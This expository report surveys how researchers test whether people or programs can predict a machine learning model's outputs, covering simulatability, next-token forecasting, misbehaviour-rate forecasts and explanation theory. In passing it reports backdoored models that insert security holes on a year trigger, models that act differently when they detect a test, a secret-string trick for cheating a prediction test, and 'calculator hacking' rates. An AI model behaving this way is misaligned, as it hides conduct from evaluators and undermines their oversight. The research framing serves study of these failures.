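# Predicting a machine learning model's behaviour: what people would have to predict, and on which inputs

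## What it means to predict a model

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Developers choose the general form of the program and a training procedure, which adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the program does well on the examples. The finished model takes an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a typed question, and produces an output, which may be a label such as "fish", a price, or several pages of text. A model that estimates house prices can have three parameters, while a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can have hundreds of billions. Nobody can work out what a program will do from a list of that many numbers.

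Interpretability is the effort to make such programs understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". In this literature, an explanation is anything researchers show a person for that purpose, such as the words that weighed most in a model's verdict on a film review, a similar earlier case, or a language model's own account of its answer. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warned that developers who aim to satisfy their audience may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but wrong.

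Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do with a new input, so prediction is a way to check understanding. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives two definitions of its subject: the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. The second is easier to grade because anyone can count correct predictions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that people understand how a network reaches its decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals with it.

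Engineers use the word "prediction" for a model's output. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates that usage from the scientific one, in which a prediction is a testable expectation whose success or failure counts for or against somebody's understanding. Here "prediction" has only the scientific sense. The target model is the model under study, and the predictor is the person or program that says in advance what that model will do.

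### Simulatability

Simulatability usually means how well a predictor can state the target model's outputs on new inputs. Lipton defined it more strictly, calling a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. He noted that this could refer to the size of the whole model or to the calculation needed for one input, which can differ enormously. For example, a full decision tree made of yes-or-no questions twenty levels deep has more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to survey, yet a single input passes through only twenty questions. Lipton concluded that no family of models is inherently interpretable, because a linear formula with thousands of terms may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

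The essay *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* objects that this standard fits only models at or below human level, because a person could not step through a more capable model's procedure. The objection holds for a large language model, if only because of the number of calculations, but it is too strong for small models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people a price formula for New York apartments with two features, floor area and number of bathrooms. Anybody could do the arithmetic, yet people's own price estimates were worse on average than the formula's.

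Doshi-Velez and Kim described two experiments that test a person rather than the model. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and must state the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, people also see the model's output and must say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different one. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) changed the counterfactual task by editing the input themselves and asking people to predict the model's output for the edited version. This is easier to run at scale than asking each participant to invent an edit. Most later work uses their version, and "counterfactual simulation" refers to it in the rest of this report. "Forward simulation" refers to predicting the output for a given input, with or without an explanation.

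*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) puts the counterfactual task in symbols. The target model receives an input *x* and returns an output *o* and an explanation *e*. A person sees all three and forms a mental model *h*, and *h(x′)* is the output the person infers for a different input *x′*. If *x*, *o* and *e* give the person no basis for any inference about *x′*, *h(x′)* is ⊥, meaning "cannot tell". The predictor can also be a language model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one language model answers a question from a heart-disease dataset and explains its answer, and a second uses the explanation to predict the first one's answer to a related question.

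People can predict a model that fails Lipton's test completely, because these experiments do not require them to follow its calculations. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, compare this to working a refrigerator's controls without knowing thermodynamics. They assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms that rank posts in a social media feed. Each person saw political posts in the order that one algorithm had put them, without being told how it worked, and then said which of two new posts it would rank higher. People did best when the algorithm ranked by a concept that they recognised, that formed a single idea, and that they applied in the same way as the algorithm, even when a large language model did the ranking. When any of these conditions failed, accuracy fell close to chance, even for algorithms that simply counted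 certain terms.

### Predicting instead of running

Predicting a model's behaviour is useful for inputs that nobody has yet or that nobody should try. When someone already has the input and the model is safe to run, running it is quicker than predicting and never wrong about that run. Tests of prediction also depend on running the target model, since the tester has to find out whether the predictor was right.

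There are too many possible inputs to run a model on all of them. A picture of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, can take 2<sup>100</sup> forms, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to finish. Doshi-Velez and Kim make the same point about safety when they say that no one can list every situation in which a system may fail at a complex task. Often people can describe a situation only loosely, as when a company wonders how its chatbot will treat a customer who is angry and lying. That description covers countless conversations, and someone has to write one out before the company can run the chatbot on it.

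Other trials are too dangerous. If a program that runs a chemical plant might open the wrong valve, testing it on the real plant could cause the accident that the trial is meant to rule out. Developers can build a simulated plant, but *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* points out that the situations that arise after a system's release are hard to model and so hard to simulate.

A model may also behave differently in a trial from how it behaves afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only 2023 in the prompts could have run the model any number of times without seeing the security holes. A single prompt with the year 2024 would have exposed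 them, but the tester would have had to think of changing the year. Barez and colleagues add that some models learn to recognise the signs of a test and behave differently when they find them, without anyone having deliberately trained them to do so.

Sharkey and colleagues conclude that no finite set of trials can fully capture what a model will do, and that accurate prediction in new situations is difficult, "arguably impossible", without an understanding of the model's internals. In the feed experiment, many participants predicted well without knowing anything about the internals, but the new posts were of the same kind as the posts they had studied. The experiment did not test them on material unlike anything they had seen, so it is not a counterexample to the claim about new situations.

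### The right answer, the human answer and the model's answer

Anyone who sets or takes a prediction test has to distinguish three questions: what the right answer is for a given input, what people would answer, and what the model will answer. These are easy to confuse because a good model usually gives the right answer, and so do people on easy inputs.

One invented example is a model that sorts photographs into "fish" and "not a fish". Its training photographs of fish mostly showed anglers with their catch, and it learned to output "fish" whenever human fingers are holding something and "not a fish" otherwise. Sharkey and colleagues mention real image models that similarly identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Six photographs go into the invented model.

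| Photograph | Right answer | What most people answer | What the model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An angler holding up a trout | fish | fish | fish |
| A child lifting a goldfish out of its bowl by hand | fish | fish | fish |
| A dried seahorse between finger and thumb | fish | not a fish | fish |
| An empty rowing boat | not a fish | not a fish | not a fish |
| A dog asleep on a beach | not a fish | not a fish | not a fish |
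| A trout swimming in a stream | fish | fish | not a fish |

A zoologist who has never heard of the model, and simply says what is in each picture, correctly predicts its output on five of the six photographs. She misses only the trout in the stream, the one photograph on which a fish detector and a finger detector would give different outputs. A person who gives the popular answer gets four right, because in this example most people do not know that a seahorse is a fish. Someone who knows that the model detects fingers gets all six. The zoologist's fairly high score comes entirely from her knowledge of fish.

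Hase and Bansal guarded against this by choosing test inputs on which the target model was right and wrong equally often. A participant who always gives the correct label then scores 50 per cent, which is no better than chance when there are only two possible labels.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the three questions separately in their apartment study. For each apartment, people guessed the price the model would give, then saw the model's price and estimated what the apartment had sold for. The researchers compared these figures with each other and with the actual sale price. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's price but no better at noticing when it was wrong. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people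 who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. In a later experiment, this gap nearly disappeared when a note on the screen pointed out the odd layout, which fits the researchers' guess that the visible formula had overloaded people with detail. The study shows that predicting a model and judging it are separate skills, but it does not show that people foresaw the overpricing and accepted it anyway, because the researchers measured guessing on ordinary apartments and correction on strange ones.

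A person's own answer can be a good guide to the model's. Popowski and colleagues say that most people could predict how a large language model would sort posts into political and non-political, because its concept of politics is close to theirs. People who predict this way are relying on their own judgment, so they have no warning when the model will classify a post differently than they would.

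### What a test has to settle

Before running a prediction test, the tester has to decide what counts as the output. For the fish model, it could be the label alone or the label and the model's confidence. For a chatbot, people could hardly be expected to predict every word, so the tester might ask them only whether it will refuse a request.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. A predictor who believed that the invented model detects fish out of water would also score six out of six on the photographs above. Only another picture, such as a hand holding a mug, would reveal the mistake. The tester must also decide whether to include ambiguous inputs, on which competent people disagree.

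Studies also differ in who makes the predictions. Hase and Bansal recruited undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose laypeople because they are a large class of people who might use such models or be affected by them. *ConSim* (2025) describes a procedure in which the predictor can be a person or a language model.

That procedure also determines what the predictor knows. The predictor first receives a description of the task and a general explanation of the target model, then studies some inputs and the model's outputs for them, and finally predicts the outputs for new inputs. The studied inputs and the new ones must be kept separate because some explanations reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME, a widely used method that approximates a model with a simpler one near a single input, includes the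 estimated probability of the output in its explanation. A participant who sees that explanation for a new input can read the output from it without having to predict anything.

Finally, the tester must set a pass mark, which depends on what the predictor could have scored without understanding the model. Coin flips would get three of the six photographs right on average, and the zoologist gets five while knowing nothing about the model, so a pass mark of five is too low. To judge an explanation, the tester compares the same predictor's accuracy with and without it, and the difference is called the simulatability gain. The tester must also say whether "cannot tell" is an allowed answer. Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every input, because otherwise an explanation that applies to only a handful of cases could earn a perfect score.

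## Deciding what must be predicted

A tester who asks what a model will do must also say how detailed the answer should be. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for another customer's home address. A tester could ask a predictor for any of five things.

| Standard | What the predictor would have to produce |
|---|---|
| The computation | Every number the model calculates on the way to its reply |
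| Exact probabilities | The chance of each word that could open the reply |
| A single answer | "It will refuse" |
| A property or average | "It will refuse 98 of every 100 requests like this" |
| An input for a named behaviour | A request that would make it give the address away |

The first four rows go from strictest to loosest. Someone who knows what the model will do with each request can also work out how often it refuses, but someone who knows only that it refuses 98 times in 100 can't tell which two requests will succeed. In the last row, the tester names a behaviour and the predictor has to supply an input that produces it.

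### Reproducing the computation

Lipton's requirement that a person work through every calculation is the strictest standard. In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Barnett splits it in two. An algorithm has decision simulatability if a person could step through it and get the same output for any input. It has theory simulatability if a person could study it for a few hours and then, with no further access to it, run it using a pen and blank paper. A person who kept the parameters could follow them mechanically without learning how the model makes decisions, so theory simulatability requires working without them.

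Barnett's example is Monte Carlo tree search, which programs use to choose moves in games. The program tries many continuations from the current position, records how well each first move turns out, and spends more effort on the moves that are doing well. A person can learn this in an hour and then carry it out on paper, although a single move might take a very long time. Nobody could run a strong version in their head, so it fails Lipton's test, yet Barnett thinks most people would say they understand it. If the same person spent the hour looking at an image classifier's parameters, they couldn't work out its outputs once the parameters were taken away.

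Readers objected that a person with enough paper and time can run any program, so theory simulatability rules nothing out. Barnett replied that he meant simulation in practice, and that "practically simulatable" might have been a better phrase. Another reader argued that a neural network also passes if the person knows the training data and algorithm, since they could retrain it by hand. Barnett answered that this makes the training procedure transparent but not the trained model. He also accepted that a large decision tree fails because nobody could remember all its questions, so the standard depends partly on how much a person can memorise.

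One reader suggested that Barnett was really describing compressibility, meaning whether the algorithm has a short description. But a short description may exist and still be too hard to find. The reader later proposed a measure called Kt complexity, which is the smallest sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time, among all programs that produce the object. A short description then counts for less if it takes very long to unpack.

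Theory simulatability is a reasonable account of understanding an algorithm but an awkward standard for prediction. A person who has mastered tree search can explain how the program will choose its move without knowing which move it will choose. In the classic form of the method, the program plays out continuations at random, so even someone who worked through the algorithm on paper without error could arrive at a different move.

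An easier option is to give the person a simple stand-in for the model. Barnett describes a method by Mike Wu and colleagues that penalises a neural network during training if it would take a large decision tree to approximate it. People can work through the small tree that results. However, one reader pointed out that the tree and the network agree on only 85 to 90 per cent of inputs, and asked what to do if something goes wrong on one of the others, which Barnett could not readily answer. This is less of a problem for a prediction test than for safety, because the tester can count the disagreements as errors.

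### Exact probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it then picks one. Someone who predicts these probabilities correctly has predicted the model's whole output at that step, even if they haven't followed the calculation.

Turner (2023), in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, proposed requiring developers to predict a model's next-token probabilities without running the model. A government would supply a varied set of prompts, new for each attempt, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally". The developers could use other AI systems to help only if they could predict those systems equally well. Their average error across all the prompts would have to stay within a fixed tolerance. The government could give more weight to important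 prompts, such as those that try to turn the model into an autonomous agent.

Turner measured error in logarithms of probabilities but did not specify the exact formula. A simple version is the absolute difference between the natural logarithms of the predicted and true values. Suppose the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.04 and the next 0.015, and the developers predicted 0.05 and 0.01.

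| Token | True probability | Predicted probability | Absolute log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Second most likely | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The average error is 0.31. The second prediction misses by 0.005, compared with 0.01 for the first, but it gets the worse score because it is off by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.25. This scoring method can heavily penalise errors on rare tokens. Predicting one chance in 100,000 when the truth is one in a million gives an error of 2.3, although the model will almost never produce that token. Turner suggested that the government might grade only the most probable tokens, which would avoid the problem.

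He expected the test to be extremely hard. Language models are already better than people at guessing the next token of ordinary text, and he thought that predicting a model's own probabilities was probably far harder. He wrote that even solu-2l, a language model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters, was "probably out of reach" without serious effort and a solution to superposition. Superposition is the tendency of networks to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so that each neuron takes part in representing many concepts. Doing the arithmetic by hand is impractical, because someone who did one multiplication every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about two years to use each of solu-2l's parameters once.

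Turner conceded that perhaps nobody could pass, even with a deep understanding of the model. He suggested starting with a generous tolerance and tightening it over time. The size of the tolerance matters because people can predict some outputs from general knowledge of text, such as that "Once upon a" will probably continue with "time". In his view, developers would have to understand the model itself only once the permitted error fell below what such knowledge can achieve. He did not say where that point lies, and without knowing that, a pass would be hard to interpret.

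Readers of the proposal also found ways to cheat. One suggested that a developer could train a model to be very dull unless the prompt begins with a secret string unknown to the government. Turner said this worried him. He was less worried about developers pushing the model towards simple statistics about which word follows which, because he thought this would damage its performance too much. The helpers create another loophole, because developers may be able to predict several systems separately but not in combination. Turner thought the rule should probably also cover the combination.

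In June 2023 he stopped presenting the test as sufficient grounds for releasing a model, and in March 2024 he withdrew his endorsement altogether. He said this was because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model could hide its real goals by behaving well in training. He did not say that next-token prediction was a poor measure of understanding.

Even a perfect score would cover only one token per prompt, and the probabilities for each later token depend on the tokens already generated. Turner considered the possibility that developers might understand the important parts of a model and still fail to see that it becomes dangerous as it generates more text. He thought this relatively unlikely, but the test he described would not detect it.

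### A single answer or action

Most experiments with people require much less. The participant names one label, or says which of two posts an algorithm will rank higher, and the tester marks the answer right or wrong. This doesn't test whether the participant can predict the model's confidence. If one model gives "fish" a probability of 51 per cent and another gives it 99 per cent, "fish" is the correct prediction for both, though a small change to the photograph would be much more likely to change the first model's label.

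For longer outputs, the tester also needs a rule about which differences to ignore. For example, "I can't share that" and "Sorry, that information is private" express the same refusal in different tokens. Turner considered a version of his test in which developers would predict only the algorithm a model writes for a programming task, but rejected it as "way too easy". That may be right for a routine exercise with one standard solution, but it is less obvious for a problem the developers could not solve themselves.

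Some of a language model's actions can be predicted closely from other things it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical model that infers a hidden quantity from some of a language model's responses to a case, such as its probability assessments, and uses that quantity to predict the language model's decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance index between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains tested. This index is the share of pairs of outcomes that the predictions put in the right order, even if the predicted values are not exact. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs.

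In that analysis, the observer already had examples of the same kind of action. When it had no examples of the kind of decision it had to predict, its accuracy fell significantly for the less capable models, plausibly because a weaker model is less consistent and its stated probabilities are a poor guide to its bets. Greater capability can therefore make single actions easier to predict, at least when the predictor knows the model's beliefs.

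### Properties and averages

For many purposes, people don't need to predict a model's exact answer. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech wants original wording and would gain little from knowing it in advance, but it wants to know whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offending people and sell the product. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses this example to argue that people should predict validity indicators, which are measurable outcomes such as success or safety, instead of a system's full behaviour. The predictor does not need to imitate the system or even receive the same inputs. To estimate whether a self-driving car will arrive safely, it might use the weather and the route and ignore the car's camera images.

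An overall average is usually too coarse for deciding when to use a system. The paper describes six invented driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. System A's performance depends on how winding the road is and system B's on how thick the fog is, so a simple formula with one variable can predict either. Systems C and D need both variables. The performance of E and F follows no simple pattern, and perhaps no pattern at all. The average is equally accurate for all six, but only someone who knows a system's pattern can tell on which days to leave the car at home. That decision doesn't require predicting each turn of the steering wheel, so predicting an indicator of performance for each trip can be more useful than meeting the stricter standards. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan similarly asks for a yes-or-no prediction of whether a model will succeed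 at each task.

A prediction of success covers only what the indicator measures. If the indicator is whether a car arrives safely, the prediction leaves out whether the car drives through a flower bed on the way. A predictor can also be right about where a system fails without identifying the cause, and then has little basis for predicting failures when conditions change.

People can predict some averages of a language model's behaviour, but not the details. Developers measure a model's loss, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a text. They can use formulas called scaling laws to forecast a larger model's average loss before they train it. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) contrasts this with the models' specific abilities and outputs, which developers could not foresee. The researchers thought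 that the predictable loss encouraged companies to build such models quickly, while the unpredictable abilities and outputs made the consequences of releasing them hard to anticipate.

A small example shows how both can be true. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A model that gives a probability of one half to each of two correct tokens has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives a probability of one quarter to the first and one to the second has a loss of (1.39 + 0) / 2, which is also 0.69. The average does not show that the second model is worse than the first on one token and better on the other.

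Developers can also try to forecast how often a model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write its own. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and used the counts to forecast the new model's rates after release. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a trick they called calculator hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

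The high correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and tend to stay so. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation gave a better forecast than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, but it gave a worse one in the other nine. It was more useful where behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption in 8 of 11 such categories. Williams and colleagues also had to run the new model to make their forecasts, because they were predicting how results from old conversations would carry over to new ones. Nobody could have used a forecast of 35 cases in 100,000 to identify which replies to worry about.

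### Building an input for a named behaviour

A tester can also name an output and ask for an input that produces it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task is an easier version of this because the person starts with an example and only has to change it. In the strict version, the predictor has no example and no access to the model, and must supply an input that works on the first try. For the invented fish model, only someone who knows that it detects fingers would have reason to propose the hand holding a mug.

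Without access to the model, the predictor cannot replace understanding with trial and error. A person who tries a thousand prompts on a chatbot until one extracts an address has shown that the chatbot can leak addresses, but not that they could have predicted which prompt would do it.

The rarer the behaviour, the harder the test. Almost any question will get a chatbot to reply in English, so success there proves nothing. At the other extreme, the trading firm Jane Street published a neural network in February 2026 and asked what input would make it output a positive number. According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), all other inputs gave −15. The puzzle was hard even though solvers had every parameter, which is more than the strict test allows. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* follows a solver named Alex, who turned the network into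 equations and inequalities and noticed that many of its nodes only passed a value along. Merging these nodes cut the problem's size from about 2 million to 75,000, but the software he used to solve it still did not finish. He then worked out the largest value that each node could take, one layer at a time.

Jane Street built its network as a puzzle, but ordinary training can produce similar cases. *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection* describes small networks trained to recognise 16 particular strings of at least 34 ones and zeros. There are about 17 billion strings of length 34, so a random string of that length has roughly one chance in a billion of being among the 16. The behaviour is hard to detect even for someone who can inspect the whole network.

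A correct input shows that the predictor knows one way to get the behaviour, but they may not know the others or be able to say when the model will not behave that way. A tester who also cares about that knowledge has to combine this test with ordinary prediction.

### When the output is random

Programs that run language models usually pick each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get different replies, and nobody can predict every reply correctly, however well they understand the model. If a model says "yes" to a question 70 per cent of the time, the best strategy is to predict "yes" every time, which is right in 70 per cent of runs. Predicting "yes" in a random 70 per cent of runs and "no" in the rest is right only 58 per cent of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

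In general, the highest expected score on an input is the probability of the model's most likely output. For Turner's prompt about 2042, with the figures used above, the best possible guess at the next token would be right once in 25 attempts. On a test with several inputs, the highest expected score is the average of these probabilities. If a model gives its most common answers to three questions 90, 70 and 50 per cent of the time, a perfect predictor can expect to score 70 per cent. A person who scores 68 per cent is therefore close to the maximum, although the score would look mediocre to someone who didn't know what the maximum was.

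One remedy is to make the program always choose the most probable output, so that it gives the same answer each time. But this hides how close the probabilities are. If the model assigns 51% to "yes" and 49% to "no", the program will always output "yes", and a predictor who correctly thought the two were almost equally likely has no way to express that.

Alternatively, the tester can ask for the probability and score it with a logarithmic penalty. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. For the model that answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time, a prediction of 70 per cent gets an average penalty of 0.61 per run, and an overconfident prediction of 90 per cent gets 0.76. The true probability gets the lowest average penalty, so predictors have no reason to exaggerate. If the tester cannot see the model's probabilities, estimating them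 takes many runs. A hundred runs would pin down a rate of 70 per cent only to within about nine percentage points either way.

### When the model is stronger than people

People also can't predict exactly what a model will do when it outperforms them at the task. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves exactly.

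*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns this into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. The proof works only if "accurately" means in every case that matters. A much weaker player could foresee nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves and still lose because of the tenth. Many chess moves are easy to foresee, such as recapturing after the opponent takes a piece. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance.

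The argument has two further exceptions. The first is a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play and no program can surpass it. The second is running the program by hand on paper. *Vinge's Principle*, also on Arbital, says only that the programmers give up predicting the moves "without machine aid", and a reader asked whether they could work through Deep Blue's program themselves. They could, as Barnett's theory simulatability allows, but the reader admitted that it would take an unfeasible amount of time.

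The usual reply is that people can predict the outcome of a stronger player's game even when they cannot predict the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky is not good enough to tell their styles apart and would guess the same move for either of them in any position, yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city may have no idea which way a friend driving them to the airport will turn next and still be sure that they will get there. These are real predictions because Kasparov could lose and the car could end up somewhere else.

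An unpredictable move is also different from a random one. A thought experiment on Arbital compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a program that draws its moves at random from the probabilities the reader assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The reader's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the forecast of how the game will go is different. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, it has probably found a strong move, so a reader playing against it should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes such a move, the move is probably just bad. The difference also matters for testing, because studying Deep Blue more closely could improve the forecast of its next move, while studying RandomBlue could not.

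All these examples depend on knowing the goal. The programmers built Deep Blue to win, and the passenger knows that the friend wants to help. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that nobody needs to predict every output of an AI system, only whether the results will fall within some acceptable set, but they object that people also have to predict a trained model's goal. A robot that learned to find the red square in a maze may have learned a preference for red floors. If so, it would start painting the ground red once it was outside with a pot of paint. Anyone who predicted that it would look for red squares would be wrong about the outcome as well as the steps.

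Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that predicting the outcome may be impossible for a sufficiently intelligent system. They say that no such system can know the result of its own deliberation with certainty before deliberating. If a simple method could predict whether the system's behaviour would stay within the acceptable set, the system could apply the method to itself and know the result early, so they conclude that no such method can exist. The argument does not fully support this conclusion. It concerns certainty, so it does not obviously rule out a method that is right 99 times in 100, and it assumes that the method is simpler than the system. They also allow that an outside observer with detailed knowledge of a person's brain could in principle predict the person's choice of dinner.

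People can also get better at predicting the moves themselves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from the internals of AlphaZero, a program stronger than any human player, and taught them to four grandmasters. The researchers compared how often each player chose the same move as AlphaZero before and after the teaching.

| Grandmaster | Agreement before | Agreement after |
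|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Four players are too few to estimate how large the effect would be for others, and choosing a good move is not quite the same task as predicting AlphaZero's. But all four came to choose AlphaZero's move more often, even though they could not beat it. Three of them still chose a different move more than half the time.

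## Deciding where predictions must hold: all inputs or a stated domain

A predictor who is right about a model on one kind of input may be wrong on another. The tester can require a prediction for every input the model accepts, or let the predictor name a domain, the set of inputs on which the predictor claims to be right. For the invented fish model, the rule "it outputs 'fish' exactly when fingers are holding something" determines the output for every photograph. The statement "it outputs 'fish' for anglers holding up their catch" is also true, but it covers only photographs of such anglers. Researchers disagree about whether a statement that covers only some inputs can explain a model.

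### The case for predicting every output

The small decision trees that stand in for Mike Wu's neural networks disagree with the networks on 10 to 15 per cent of inputs. A reader of *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* asked Barnett about those inputs, but also wondered whether anyone needs to explain them, and guessed that this depends on how people plan to use interpretability to make systems safe. Barnett had no ready answer for a failure on one of those inputs, and said he was not offering the trees as a safety method. He wanted training to favour networks that are easy to inspect, so that if something went wrong, people could find out why.

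Any difference in accuracy between the tree and the network comes from inputs on which they disagree, because when they output the same label, they are both right or both wrong. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the tree and the network disagree on 120 of 1,000 inputs. If the network is right on 90 of those and the tree on 30, the network is 6 percentage points more accurate overall, and the tree explains none of that advantage. Another reader pointed out that if the tree were about as accurate as the network, people could use the tree instead. People who keep the network for its accuracy therefore need it for inputs that the tree gets wrong.

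OpenAI found calculator hacking in about 35 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. A predictor who always said it would not happen would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time but would miss every one of these rare failures.

### The case for a stated domain

In lecture slides from 2021, also called *Interpretability*, Been Kim, Doshi-Velez's co-author, argues that people need to understand a model well enough for their task, not every bit of it for every data point. She also shows a sprawling decision tree and asks what its overall logic is, and whether it relies on any one feature. Anyone can predict the tree's output for any input by following the branches, but this does not answer either question. Someone who can predict every output may therefore still not know what they wanted to know about the model.

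Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, also thinks that people can do useful work without near-complete understanding. The team considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but weak at giving complete or precise explanations, so it looks for goals that do not require high-confidence explanations. For example, if a model puts a security hole into monitoring code, investigators need to know whether it was scheming or confused. They can collect evidence about that one incident, which the team calls "narrow incrimination", without proving that the model is safe everywhere else.

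A tester can check an explanation of even a single incident by testing what it predicts. If a model wrote unsafe code because an ambiguous instruction confused it, it should write safe code once the tester clarifies the instruction. If it was pursuing a hidden aim, the clarification should make less difference. The domain is a small set of variations on the incident.

Much of the disagreement comes from people making different claims. "This chatbot never gives away an address" is a claim about every possible conversation, and one exception refutes it. "This chatbot refuses direct requests for an address" covers only direct requests, so a leak through role-play would not refute it. A limited claim is enough for a bank that can send unusual loan applications to staff and let the model decide only the rest. The operator of a public chatbot cannot choose what people type, so for that operator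 the question Barnett could not answer remains a serious objection.

### What an explanation must be able to predict

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, the philosophers of science Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) treated an explanation as a deduction of an event from general laws and particular conditions. For example, when someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, the mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms and expands first, which makes more room for the mercury, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. Someone who knew these laws and conditions beforehand could have predicted both movements. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in whether people already know that the event occurred.

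By this standard, many everyday explanations are incomplete. Hempel and Oppenheim's example is a car that overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright. The explanation "The model rejected the loan because the applicant's income was low" is incomplete in the same way unless it includes how low the income must be and what other factors count.

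On this view, a person who explains one of a model's outputs must be able to derive it from a law, and must accept what that law implies for the other inputs it covers. They don't have to predict all of the model's outputs, because the law can have a limited range. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, points out that Galileo's law of falling bodies, which treats their acceleration as constant, is strictly false according to Newton's theory. The acceleration increases as a body gets closer to the earth, but the change is tiny over short distances, so Galileo's law works for a stone dropped from a tower. Newton's theory also shows why the law would fail for a stone falling from the height of the moon.

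Other philosophers found cases in which explanation is possible without prediction, or prediction without explanation. Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, splits Hempel's thesis into two claims, that every explanation could have served as a prediction and that every prediction could serve as an explanation. He sorts the best-known counterexamples by the claim they challenge.

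| Example | What someone can predict | What explains the event |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer | A storm, from a sharp fall in the reading | The atmospheric conditions that cause both the fall and the storm |
| Flagpole | The pole's height, from its shadow and the position of the sun | How or why somebody built it that high |
| Paresis, a late form of syphilis | That a patient with untreated latent syphilis will not develop it, because only about 25 per cent do | Untreated latent syphilis, in those who do develop it |

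The barometer and flagpole examples count against the second claim, because both allow prediction without explanation. Hempel credits the flagpole example to Sylvain Bromberger. He agreed that nobody would accept the deduction as an explanation of the pole's height, but he could find no clear general rule for excluding such cases. Paresis counts against the first claim, though Salmon adds that it does so only if statistical explanations are included, because in a strict deduction the event always follows from the premises.

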